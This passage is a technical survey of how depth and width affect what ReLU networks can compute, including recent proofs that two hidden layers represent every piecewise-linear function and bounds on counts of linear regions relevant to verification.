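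The proof counts parameters. It records each network's outputs at 2k⁴ input points as one list of numbers. Varying the weights of the wide networks produces every list in a region of positive volume. The narrow networks have only about k⁴ parameters, so their lists fill no volume, just as a curve cannot fill a square. Almost every wide network in the family therefore differs from every narrow one.

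Because the weights are bounded, every narrow network must differ from the target by at least some fixed positive amount. Otherwise, some sequence of narrow networks would converge to one that matched the target exactly, which is impossible. Without the bound, the weights could grow forever along the sequence, so the theorem does not rule out narrow networks that approximate the target ever more closely as their weights grow.

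Whether the narrow network is larger depends on whether size is measured in neurons or weights. At k = 100, the wide network has 40,000 neurons and the narrow one has up to 101,000, so the narrow one fails despite having more neurons. But the wide network has about 400 million weights, while the narrow one has about 100 million.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether somewhat larger narrow networks could approximate random target networks with two hidden layers. They drew the targets' weights from a standard normal distribution and the biases uniformly from −1 to 1. For each target, they trained a network with k + 1 hidden layers and width 3k^1.5, three times the width in the theorem. They measured the mean squared error on 20,000 evenly spaced inputs for one-dimensional targets and 40,000 for two-dimensional ones. They also trained on half of these inputs. Each row of the table covers 50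 targets.

| Inputs | k | Target width | Trained network: width, hidden layers | Worst error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 16, 4 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 24, 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 34, 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 16, 4 | 0.0087 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 24, 5 | 0.0189 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 34, 6 | 0.0301 | 0.0080 |

The errors are small compared with the targets' values, which varied on a scale of about 10. Even the largest error, 0.0301, corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.17.

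In each successful case, training found a good narrow approximation of the target, but this does not show that every wide network has one. The targets were random rather than chosen to be difficult, and 50 draws can easily miss rare hard cases. Only the setting with one input and k = 5 meets the theorem's condition that k ≥ n + 4. The trained networks were also not very narrow (16 neurons against 18 in the smallest setting), and they had roughly twice as many parameters as their targets.

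The experiment used at most two inputs, so it could not show whether the required network size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The average error was about six times higher with two inputs than with one, but this could be because either the networks were too small or training did not find the best weights.

### Copying a wide network into a narrow one

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, answered the question: narrow networks never need to be exponentially larger. Their theorem covers any target network with L hidden layers of width n, as long as

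- its d inputs lie between −A and A, and n is at least d,
- its weights lie between −B and B, and
- the probability density of the inputs has an upper limit.

For any ε > 0 and δ > 0, some ReLU network of width max(5d, 10) has an output within ε of the target network's with probability at least 1 − δ. Its depth and number of parameters are both on the order of n²L² log(ABn/ε). The target has on the order of n²L parameters, so the ReLU network is larger only by a factor of about L log(ABn/ε).

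The copy stores a whole layer of the target in one number by rounding the neurons' outputs and joining their binary digits, as the encoder of Park and colleagues does with the inputs. To compute a neuron in the next layer, it reads each stored value in turn, multiplies it by the corresponding weight and adds the result to a running total. It then appends the neuron's output to a new number that represents the next layer. The copy reads the stored values using repeated tents, which form a sawtooth that can pick out a binary digit. Rounding errors may grow at every layer of the target, so the number of digits has to grow with L, which explains the extra factor.

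The copy is narrow because it handles the target's weights one at a time, which also makes it very deep. A million weights connect two layers of 1,000 neurons, so the copy would have millions of layers.

The constructed network's weights may also be exponentially large. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir give a version with no weight above 2, but it needs on the order of n³L³ parameters, times squared logarithms. Another version reduces the width to max(d + 2, 10), close to the minimum for universal approximation, and increases the number of parameters in the original construction by at most a factor of d and a logarithm.

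None of these copies would preserve a safety proof, because the input falls with probability δ in a set where the error has no useful limit. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir also constructed an exact copy, which agrees with the target at every input and has width 2(d + L) and (2n)^L + 1 hidden layers. For a target of width 100, that is 201 hidden layers if the target has one, 40,001 if it has two and about 8 million if it has three. The number grows so quickly because the copy recomputes early neurons each time a later neuron uses them.

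When error is measured on average, reducing a network's depth can make it exponentially larger, while reducing its width to a small multiple of the number of inputs increases its size by only a polynomial factor.

### The barrier from circuit complexity

Eldan and Shamir compared one hidden layer with two, and Telgarsky compared shallow networks with far deeper ones. Neither result shows whether, for example, using four hidden layers instead of three can reduce the number of neurons exponentially. For ten years, nobody could prove an exponential gap in size between two fixed depths when the shallower network had at least two hidden layers.

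This difficulty is closely related to an old one about threshold circuits. A threshold circuit is a network whose inputs are zeros and ones, and whose neurons (called gates) output 1 if a weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The output gate counts as a layer. Researchers have proved that some functions need exponentially many gates in two layers but few in three, provided the two-layer circuit's weights are not too large. For three layers, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the best lower bound is still about n^1.5 gates for n inputs, which is far from exponential.

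Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, connected depth gaps in neural networks to depth gaps in threshold circuits. Suppose some function needs more than polynomially many neurons with h hidden layers, where h is at least 3, but only polynomially many with some larger fixed number of layers. Under mild assumptions, a similar gap must then exist between threshold circuits with h − 1 layers and deeper ones. Proving such a gap for neural networks with h = 3 would settle the open question about two-layer circuits with arbitrary weights, and proving one with h = 4 would settle the question about three layers.

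The connection comes from a way of removing large weights. Vardi and Shamir showed how to replace a network with one that is about three times as deep and has only small weights. Most layers of the new network form a threshold circuit that works on rounded inputs. If a shallower circuit could compute the same outputs, substituting it would give a shallower network. So if a function requires a deep network, the resulting circuit must also require many layers.

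Razborov and Rudich discovered a further obstacle in the 1990s, which applies from h = 5 onwards. Most known proofs of circuit lower bounds use a property that many functions have but no function computed by a small circuit has, and that is easy to check from a function's full table of values. Such a property would also distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which are easy to compute but look random. Small threshold circuits with four layers can compute functions that researchers believe are pseudorandom. If they are right, no "natural" proof of this kind can rule out small threshold circuits with four or more layers.

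The functions in the earlier proofs could not have closed the gap. Vardi and Shamir noted that, as far as they knew, all of these functions depended either on the distance from the origin or on a single input, at least after a simple reduction. They proved that, for such functions, networks with any larger fixed number of hidden layers are no more powerful than networks with two.

Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, extended the barrier to comparisons with networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. They call a function benign if its steepness is at most polynomial in the number of inputs and an algorithm can compute it in exponential time. Proving that polynomial-size networks with three hidden layers cannot approximate even one benign function would settle an open problem about circuits.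 Telgarsky's sawtooth avoids this barrier because it is too steep to be benign.

### Separations proved in 2026

Safran proved in August 2026 that, at any fixed depth, adding one hidden layer can save an exponential amount of width. For every h ≥ 1, there are functions of d inputs that a network with h + 1 hidden layers and width on the order of d⁴ computes exactly. On these functions, any network with h hidden layers and width at most 2^d/(2dh) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 50 inputs and h = 3, the shallower network would need at least about 3.8 trillion neurons in its widest layer to get below that error, while d⁴ is about 6 million. The proof removes one layer at a time, by showing that a good approximation of one function in the series would yield a good approximation of the previous function by a network with one layer fewer.

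These functions take values between 0 and 1 and have slope at most 1, but all the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Scaling the inputs down to an ordinary range makes the functions exponentially steep, like the sawtooth. The theorem does not contradict the barrier, because the barrier assumes that most inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. Safran leaves open whether the same gap exists at a moderate scale.

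For exact computation, Safran found a less steep example on the unit cube, with steepness on the order of √d. A network with three hidden layers of polynomial width can compute it, but one with two hidden layers needs exponentially many neurons in the first to match it at every point. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) addresses a separate question, whether two hidden layers of unlimited width can represent every piecewise-linear function.

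Exactness is also central to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026). The paper uses a function that takes n bits, multiplies the primes whose bits are 1, and returns the square root of the product. For the bits 1, 0, 1 it returns √(2·5) = √10. A deep network can compute this by reading one bit per layer. In each layer, one neuron multiplies the running product by the square root of the next prime and another leaves it unchanged. The bit switches off the wrong neuron by subtracting a large number. For 100 bits, this network has 100 hidden layers of two neurons each.

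The lower bound comes from counting the paths through a network. Each path from input to output has a weight, which is the product of the weights along it, and for binary inputs the output is the sum of some of these path weights. None of the function's 2^n possible outputs is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, so the network needs at least 2^n paths. Three hidden layers of width w have on the order of w⁴ paths, so with 100 bits w has to be around 34 million.

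This gap disappears if the output may contain a small rounding error. Krishnan and Mossel point out that a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute the same function accurately to any polynomial number of binary digits. They also show that a similar gap for yes-or-no outputs, with weights of limited precision, would again imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits.

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) instead restricts the shallow network's weights, which may grow only as a tiny power of the number of inputs. For L = 3 layers, the exponent must be below 1/24,576, so the bound hardly grows.

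The barriers affect total size as well as depth. Suppose a function of d inputs is benign and computable in polynomial time, as one would expect of a practical controller. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues showed that proving that such a function needs more than on the order of d log² d neurons, at any depth, would settle whether every efficiently computable yes-or-no function has a threshold circuit of linear size. For 100 inputs, d log² d is about 4,400, ignoring the constant factor. A policy may well need far more neurons than that, but proving it would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

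## How many hidden layers exact representation needs

Depth can reduce the number of neurons a ReLU network needs. A separate question is whether a deeper network can exactly compute some function that no shallower network can, however wide. Universal approximation theorems do not answer this, because they allow some error.

With one input, a single hidden layer can compute every piecewise-linear function, since each neuron can add one bend. With two inputs, a single hidden layer cannot compute max(0, x₁, x₂). This function has three flat pieces that meet along three creases, and each crease is a half-line starting at the origin. A neuron in a single hidden layer bends the graph by the same amount along a whole straight line. If several neurons share a line, their bends can cancel, but only along the entire line. So the network cannot produce a crease that stops at the origin. Mukherjee and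 Basu published a proof of this in 2017, and *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) closed a gap in it concerning neurons that share a line.

A second hidden layer therefore adds functions. Until October 2026, nobody knew whether a third one ever does.

### Why the maximum decides the question

Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise-linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms of the form ± max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ₊₁), where each ℓ is an affine function of the inputs. The tent needs only one such term, because t(x) = −max(−2x, 2x − 2) for x between 0 and 1.

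A network that computes the maximum of n + 1 numbers can therefore serve as a building block for every piecewise-linear function of n inputs. This takes no extra hidden layers, because the first layer can incorporate the affine functions, copies of the network can run in parallel, and the output layer can add or subtract their results. Conversely, max(0, x₁, …, xₙ) is itself a piecewise-linear function of n inputs, and it needs as many hidden layers as the maximum of n + 1 numbers. So the hardest piecewise-linear functions of n inputs need exactly as many hidden layers as that maximum.

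Arora and colleagues computed the maximum of n numbers by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each comparison computes max(a, b) as a + ReLU(b − a), as in Hanin and Sellke's construction. This takes three neurons, because a passes through the layer as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). Each round uses one hidden layer and halves the count of remaining numbers, so n numbers need log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. Ten numbers are reduced to five, then three, two and one. The four layers have 15, 8, 5 and 3 neurons, including two for each number left unpaired in a round.

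Every piecewise-linear function of n inputs then needs at most log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, by Wang and Sun's theorem. That is at most three layers for five inputs and seven for a hundred.

### The conjecture that the tournament is optimal

Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no network can compute the maximum in fewer layers than the tournament. The smallest open case was the maximum of five numbers, for which the tournament takes three layers. Nobody could prove that any function at all needs three hidden layers, but several groups proved lower bounds for restricted networks:

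- Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023) proved the conjecture for networks whose weights are all integers.
- Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks with Bounded Depth*, showed that networks whose weights are finite decimals need at least log₃ n layers for the maximum of n numbers.
- Valerdi proved the conjecture for input-convex networks, whose construction guarantees a convex output.
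- Grillo, Hertrich and Loho (2025) proved a bound of order log log n for networks whose creases fit those of the maximum in a certain technical sense.

The proof for integer weights translates the problem into geometry. A maximum of linear functions corresponds to a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the functions' coefficient vectors. The maximum of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), corresponds to a line segment, the maximum of three to a triangle, and the maximum of n to a simplex, the (n − 1)-dimensional analogue of a triangle. Adding two functions corresponds to taking the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Taking the larger of two functions corresponds to taking the smallest convex solid that contains both polytopes.

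With integer weights, all the corners have whole-number coordinates. In units of the smallest simplex with such corners, every volume is a whole number. Haase, Hertrich and Loho showed that when an integer network with k hidden layers computes the function of such a polytope, every face with at least 2^k dimensions has an even volume. But the simplex for max(0, x₁, …, x_(2^k)) has 2^k dimensions and volume 1, which is odd, so k hidden layers are too few.

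Averkov and colleagues generalized this argument from 2 to any prime p. If p does not divide the denominator of any weight, a network needs at least log_p n hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. Weights written as finite decimals have denominators whose only possible prime factors are 2 and 5, so the bound applies to them with p = 3.

### The maximum of five numbers in two layers

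Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture with an explicit formula:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½ (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

The nine terms are

- P₁ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)), and P₂ is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped,
- P₃ = max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄, max(x₃, x₁) + max(x₃, x₂)), and P₄ is the same with x₃ and x₄ swapped,
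- Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄), and
- Rᵢⱼ = max(2x₅, xᵢ + xⱼ, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄).

Each term takes two layers. For P₁, the first layer computes max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) and max(x₁, x₄), and the second computes the larger of the first value and the sum of the other two.

The formula can be checked by considering which input is largest. If it is x₅, all nine terms equal 2x₅, so the five positive terms minus the four negative ones leave 2x₅, and half of that is x₅. If it is x₁, P₁ is 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs, because P₂ equals R₂₃, P₃ equals R₁₃, P₄ equals R₁₄ and Q equals R₂₄. The remaining cases follow by symmetry. For the inputs 5, 1, 2, 3 and 0, the positive terms are 10, 6, 7, 8 and 6, the negative ones are 7, 8, 6 and 6, and half the difference between the two sums is 5.

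The earlier lower bounds do not apply to the formula because it subtracts terms, which input-convex networks cannot do, and uses a non-integer weight, ½. Bakaev and colleagues applied the formula recursively to compute the maximum of 3^k + 2 numbers with k + 1 hidden layers. They compare this to Strassen's discovery that two 2 × 2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight, a small reduction that grows when the method is applied recursively.

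### From twelve numbers to any number

Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, used a computer to search for such formulas. They looked for a weighted sum of functions of the form max(S, S′) that equals the maximum, where S and S′ are sums of equally many pairwise maxima.

The maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so one can average each block over all orders and then check the formula only for inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs, the larger of xᵢ and xⱼ is the one with the higher index, so the pairwise maxima disappear. This leaves a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in exact fractions. For six numbers, four kinds of block are enough. For twelve, the solution uses 16,536 of the 12.3 million kinds available, and 1.5 million possible creases had to cancel. The system for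 thirteen was too large for the available computers.

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently used a similar search to show that two hidden layers can represent the maximum of eight numbers exactly. They called it "completely open" whether any constant number of hidden layers is enough to represent the maximum of n numbers for every n. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two are enough.

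In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich, Rueß, Stade and Yehudayoff proved this conjecture in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*. ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute every piecewise-linear function exactly, whatever the number of inputs. If the function has rational coefficients, the weights can be rational too. For each construction, the table gives the largest number of inputs for which it can compute the maximum.

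| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues | Brunck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 | no limit |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 | no limit |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 | no limit |

### The proof through pyramids

Brunck and colleagues give two proofs, of which the combinatorial one is more direct. In the geometric translation, a sum of pairwise maxima corresponds to a sum of line segments, such as a parallelepiped (a box with slanted sides). Taking the maximum of this sum and another linear function adds an apex, which forms a pyramid with the parallelepiped as its base. Two hidden layers can compute the function of any such pyramid, so it is enough to build the simplex by adding and subtracting pyramids.

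When a plane cuts a polytope in two, the functions of the two parts add up to the function of the whole plus that of the cut surface, which has one dimension fewer. A polytope with fewer dimensions than the simplex corresponds to a combination of maxima of fewer than n numbers. Induction on n handles these combinations, so the proof can ignore every lower-dimensional polytope that cutting produces.

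The first step is to enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, move its centre to the origin and cut it into pieces according to which coordinates are positive. For n = 3, this cuts the enlarged triangle into three parallelograms at the corners and three small triangles, each with its base on the middle third of a side and its tip at the centre. The small triangles are exact copies of the original, and in general n of the pieces are copies of the original simplex. Every other piece is a Minkowski sum of lower-dimensional simplices, so the proof can leave it out.

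The second step rebuilds these pieces from pyramids, each with a plus or minus sign. There is one pyramid for each choice of a coordinate v, an order of the other coordinates and any subset drawn from n − 2 positions in that order, which gives n! · 2^(n−2) pyramids, or 960 for n = 5. Brunck and colleagues count the pyramids that cover a given point, adding those with a plus sign and subtracting those with a minus sign. To do this, they treat the point's coordinates other than v as the steps of a walk that starts at 0 and ends at a level t, the negative of coordinate v. Almost all the walks cancel. The remaining walks always step up when they are below t and down when they are above it, so the paper calls them thermostat walks. Their number depends only on how many of the point's coordinates are positive, so the net count is the same throughout each piece.

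The signed pyramids thus add up to a weighted combination of the pieces. The n copies of the simplex each have weight (n − 1)!, up to a common sign, so together they count as n! copies. Dividing by n! gives the maximum of n numbers in terms of pyramids and maxima of fewer numbers.

### What AI models contributed

In both proofs, the human authors set the overall strategy and AI models supplied important parts. For the combinatorial proof, the human authors proposed generalising the construction for five numbers and combining it with ideas from the computer search. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked out small cases, found patterns in the solutions and proposed the constructions behind the two central lemmas, including the one about thermostat walks. The other proof uses homological algebra and builds each simplex by filling in its boundary. OpenAI's ChatGPT models proved a key lemma about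 which boundaries can be filled and contributed a doubling trick that makes the lemma applicable.

With little human help, Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, also translated the combinatorial proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The authors checked that the Lean definitions and statements have the intended meaning.

In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) developed a variant of the construction through proof search in Lean, using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tallavarjula and Rastegar published another proof at about the same time.

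### How wide the two layers become

Zimmermann's network, the Caterpillar Net, computes the maximum of N numbers with two hidden layers of widths

h₁ = N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1 and h₂ = 3^(N−2) C_N − N(N − 1) + 2,

where C_N is the sum, for m from 2 to N − 1, of

(N choose m) · (m!/2) · (N − m) · m^(N−m−1).

The first layer computes differences between pairs of inputs. The second combines them along caterpillars, which are trees in which every leaf is attached to one central path. C_N is an upper bound on the number of different caterpillars the network needs. For N = 3, only the m = 2 term contributes, so C₃ = 3 · 1 · 1 · 1 = 3 and the layer widths are 7 and 3 · 3 − 6 + 2 = 5. For N = 5, C₅ = 120 + 180 + 60 = 360 and the widths are 16 and 9,702.

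| Numbers compared | Caterpillar Net: first layer | Caterpillar Net: second layer | Tournament: all neurons | Tournament: hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 9,702 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 56 | about 1.25 trillion | 31 | 4 |

The first hidden layer's width grows as N² and the second's as 2^O(N log N). Even this second width is an improvement on applying the original recursive construction directly, which gives 2^(N²) neurons, up to a constant in the exponent. Zimmermann also notes that calculating the network's weights is intractable for large N.

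These widths are upper bounds, and smaller networks may exist. For example, the formula of Bakaev and colleagues for five numbers needs at most 21 neurons in the first layer and 11 in the second. If a small average error is allowed, two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs. Averkov and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Safran, Reichman and Valiant that two hidden layers of width n(n + 1) can approximate max(0, x₁, …, xₙ) as closely as desired on average. For ten numbers, one of them fixed at 0, that is a width of 90.

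Under Wang and Sun's theorem, a general function may need many maxima, which would multiply the size of the network. According to Bakaev and colleagues, the best known bound on the number of maxima grows as p^(n+1) for a function of n inputs with p different affine pieces.

### Lower bounds on the width

Safran proved that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about d²/8 to compute the maximum of d numbers, even if it only has to be correct on the unit cube. The proof shows that the first layer is useless for some three inputs. Safran first modifies the network, at most doubling the width, so that every neuron in the first layer depends on at least two inputs. He then takes a graph with a point for each input and a line between every two points, and for each neuron erases one line between two inputs that the neuron depends on. If the layer has fewer than about d²/4 neurons, a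 classical theorem of graph theory shows that a triangle remains, and its corners are the three inputs.

Every neuron then depends on at least one input outside this triangle. Setting the outside inputs to suitable, extremely negative values fixes whether each neuron is on or off, whatever the values of the three remaining inputs. The first layer becomes affine, so it can be merged into the second. The resulting network has one hidden layer and computes the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

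Repeating the argument with larger groups of inputs extends it to deeper networks. With L hidden layers, the width must be at least

0.1 · d^(1 + 1/(2^(L−1) − 1)),

as long as L + 1 is at most log₂ log₂ d. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four. The condition on L restricts the formula to very long lists, of at least 65,536 numbers when L = 3. At 100,000 numbers, three hidden layers need a width of at least 464,000, while the tournament's widest layer has 150,000 neurons but its depth is 17.

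For two hidden layers, Zimmermann cites a stronger bound by Lu, which requires at least N(N − 1)/2 − ⌊4N/3⌋ neurons in the first layer. For ten numbers, the bound is 32 neurons, while the Caterpillar Net uses 56. For large N, the two counts nearly agree. Nobody has shown that the width of the second layer has to grow at all, so the trillion neurons for ten inputs may be more than necessary.

### Weights that a computer cannot store exactly

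The two-layer networks also need unusual weights. Averkov and colleagues prove that if a prime p divides none of the weights' denominators, the network needs at least log_p n layers. So two layers can be enough only if every prime below √n divides at least one denominator. For the maximum of 100 numbers, these primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210. For 10,000 numbers, they are the primes below 100, and their product is about 2.3 · 10^36, which takes 121 bits to write. In general, the weights need on the order of √n bits. Brunck and colleagues show that a number of bits polynomial in n is enough.

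Computers normally store weights as floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of 2. A network with such weights, even if it calculates without rounding, needs at least log₃ n hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. That is three layers for ten numbers and seven for a thousand. The construction of Bakaev and colleagues uses only power-of-2 denominators and needs at most one layer more than the minimum. Rounding the weights of a two-layer network to floating-point numbers gives a network that only approximates the maximum.

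### What further layers save

When weights can be any rational or real numbers, adding hidden layers beyond the second doesn't let networks represent any new functions, but it can make a network much smaller. A network with ten hidden layers can compute the maximum of 1,000 numbers with about 3,000 neurons by comparing the numbers in pairs, as in a tournament. By Lu's bound, a network with two hidden layers needs at least 498,167 neurons in the first layer alone.

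For other functions, depth reduces the number of neurons far more. Arora and colleagues proved that for every whole number k, a ReLU network with k² hidden layers and k³ neurons can compute some function that any ReLU network with at most k hidden layers needs at least ½k^(k+1) − 1 neurons to compute. At k = 10, the deep network has 1,000 neurons in 100 hidden layers, while any network with ten or fewer hidden layers needs at least about 50 billion. A network with two hidden layers can compute the same function, but it also needs at least that many neurons, so its small depth is unlikely to make it easier to verify.

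## How many linear pieces a network has

How hard a network is to verify depends more directly on its number of linear regions than on its number of neurons. The network is affine within each region, and the region has flat sides, so searching the region for an allowed input that produces a forbidden output is usually a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The simplest exact verifier solves one linear program per region, so it needs two for the tent function, which has two regions between 0 and 1.

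The number of linear regions also measures expressive power, since a network cannot compute a function with more linear pieces than it has regions. The depth that lets a network express complicated functions can therefore also increase the computation needed to verify it.

Most of the results below count activation regions, which are sets of inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, note that these can outnumber the linear regions. This is because the network sometimes computes the same affine function on two neighbouring activation regions, for example where a whole layer outputs zero. The two counts are close for almost all choices of weights.

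### One hidden layer

Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. These hyperplanes divide the input space into regions, which we can count by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions. A third line that crosses them at two different points has three stretches. Each stretch cuts one region in two, so there are now seven.

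In general, the earlier hyperplanes divide the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one region. The new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, so if r(m, d) is the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can make,

r(m, d) = r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes, or in zero dimensions, there is one region. Starting from there, the rule C(m, j) = C(m − 1, j) + C(m − 1, j − 1) gives

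r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m. Zaslavsky proved this formula in 1975. Hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position, which means that shifting them slightly does not change the count. Random weights satisfy this with probability 1.

For 50 neurons and 5 inputs, the number of regions is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

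Fifty neurons have 2^50 on-off patterns, about 1.1 quadrillion, but only one in 475 million occurs for any input. A computer that solved 1,000 linear programs per second would check every region in 40 minutes. The number of regions depends most on the number of inputs. With m neurons and a fixed number of inputs d, it grows roughly as m^d/d!, but once there are as many inputs as neurons, all 2^m patterns can occur.

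*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses regions to prove that a control system is stable. A second network is trained as a certificate. Its output must be zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must never increase as the system moves. The certificate is affine in each region, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and checking the corners shows whether it is positive. In one example with two inputs and eight neurons, the verifier found 16 regions and returned violations in ten of them as counterexamples for further training. Eight lines in general position would make 37 regions, but they make only 16 if they all pass through a single point, and in certificates of this kind several lines naturally meet at the target state.

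### Deeper networks

A neuron in a later layer also has a boundary between the inputs that activate it and those that do not, but this boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give an example with two inputs and three neurons in the first layer, which divide the inputs into seven regions. A fourth neuron in that layer could cut at most four of them, for a total of 11. They instead put the fourth neuron in a second layer, where its boundary bends into a loop that crosses six regions, for a total of 13.

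Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, construct networks that exploit this systematically. They divide each layer's neurons into one group per input. A group of p neurons folds its input p times, so that p separate intervals all map onto the interval from 0 to 1, as the tent does with two neurons. With d inputs, the layer maps p^d boxes onto the same cube. Any pieces that later layers create in that cube then appear in every box. For hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, each at least d, some network therefore has at least

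p₁^d · p₂^d · … · p_(L−1)^d · [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

regions, where pᵢ is nᵢ/d rounded down. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved this by replacing each pᵢ with pᵢ + 1, provided that every layer has at least 3d neurons.

They also proved an upper bound. No network of these widths has more regions than the sum of

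C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L such that each jₗ is at most d, at most nₗ, and at most nₖ − jₖ for every earlier layer k. The last condition reflects what inactive neurons do. If only a few neurons in a layer are active on some region, the layer squeezes that region into a few dimensions, and later layers can cut it into fewer pieces. When every layer has at least 2d neurons, this condition has no effect and the bound is simply the product of the one-layer counts.

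The table applies these bounds to 50 neurons and 5 inputs.

| Hidden layers | Some network has at least | No network has more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of width 50 | 2,369,936 | 2,369,936 |
| 2 of width 25 | 532 million | 4.7 billion |
| 5 of width 10 | 669 million | 106 trillion |

For a fixed number of inputs d, the upper bound for a network with L layers of width n grows in proportion to n^(Ld), so it increases polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. For networks with a single input and at least three neurons per layer, Serra and colleagues found the exact maximum, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1), where nᵢ is the width of layer i. Five layers of four neurons can therefore produce 3,125 pieces, about three times as many as the sawtooth made by ten tents.

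Depth stops helping when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. A single layer of N neurons can then produce all 2^N patterns of its neurons, and no deeper network of the same size can. The order of the layers also matters, because a narrow first layer discards directions that later layers can't recover. With 22 neurons in two layers and hundreds of inputs, the upper bound is 35,443 regions if the layers have 5 and then 17 neurons, but 4,185,195 if they have 17 and then 5.

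Serra and colleagues checked this on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. They trained ten networks for each way of dividing 22 neurons between two layers and counted the regions exactly. The counts were lopsided in the same way as the bound.

### What random and trained networks have

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting a network's regions exactly is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. Experiments on larger networks therefore usually count the regions that a line or a plane crosses.

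Hanin and Rolnick proved that networks with random weights have far fewer regions than the maximum. Their theorem covers any cube of inputs above a certain size and any network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d. The average number of regions in the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(T·N)^d / d!.

The constant T depends on two assumptions. At every input, the slope of each neuron's weighted sum must be moderate on average, and the random biases (the constants inside the neurons) must not cluster too tightly around any value. The theorem also requires that no two connections share a weight. Depth does not appear in the formula, although a deep and very narrow network may have a large T.

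With one input, a neuron adds a new boundary each time its weighted sum crosses zero. For the sum to cross zero many times, it must oscillate, and the bias must fall within the range of the oscillation. This requires either steep slopes or a bias that closely matches the earlier layers. A network with random weights rarely has either, so each neuron adds only a few boundaries on average instead of multiplying the number that already exist. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network removed most of its pieces.

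The theorem describes random networks, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training:

- On MNIST, they followed lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines in each of six runs. The number of regions along a line started close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training and then recovered. It always stayed within a small factor of its starting value, while the networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images.
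- On planes through the origin and two training images, the count started near N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data.
- Networks with three hidden layers of width 32 learned random labels for points in the plane, a task that rewards having many regions. The formula N²/2 predicts 4,608 regions. The count rose as the networks memorized more points, but only by a small factor. With the most points, training failed.

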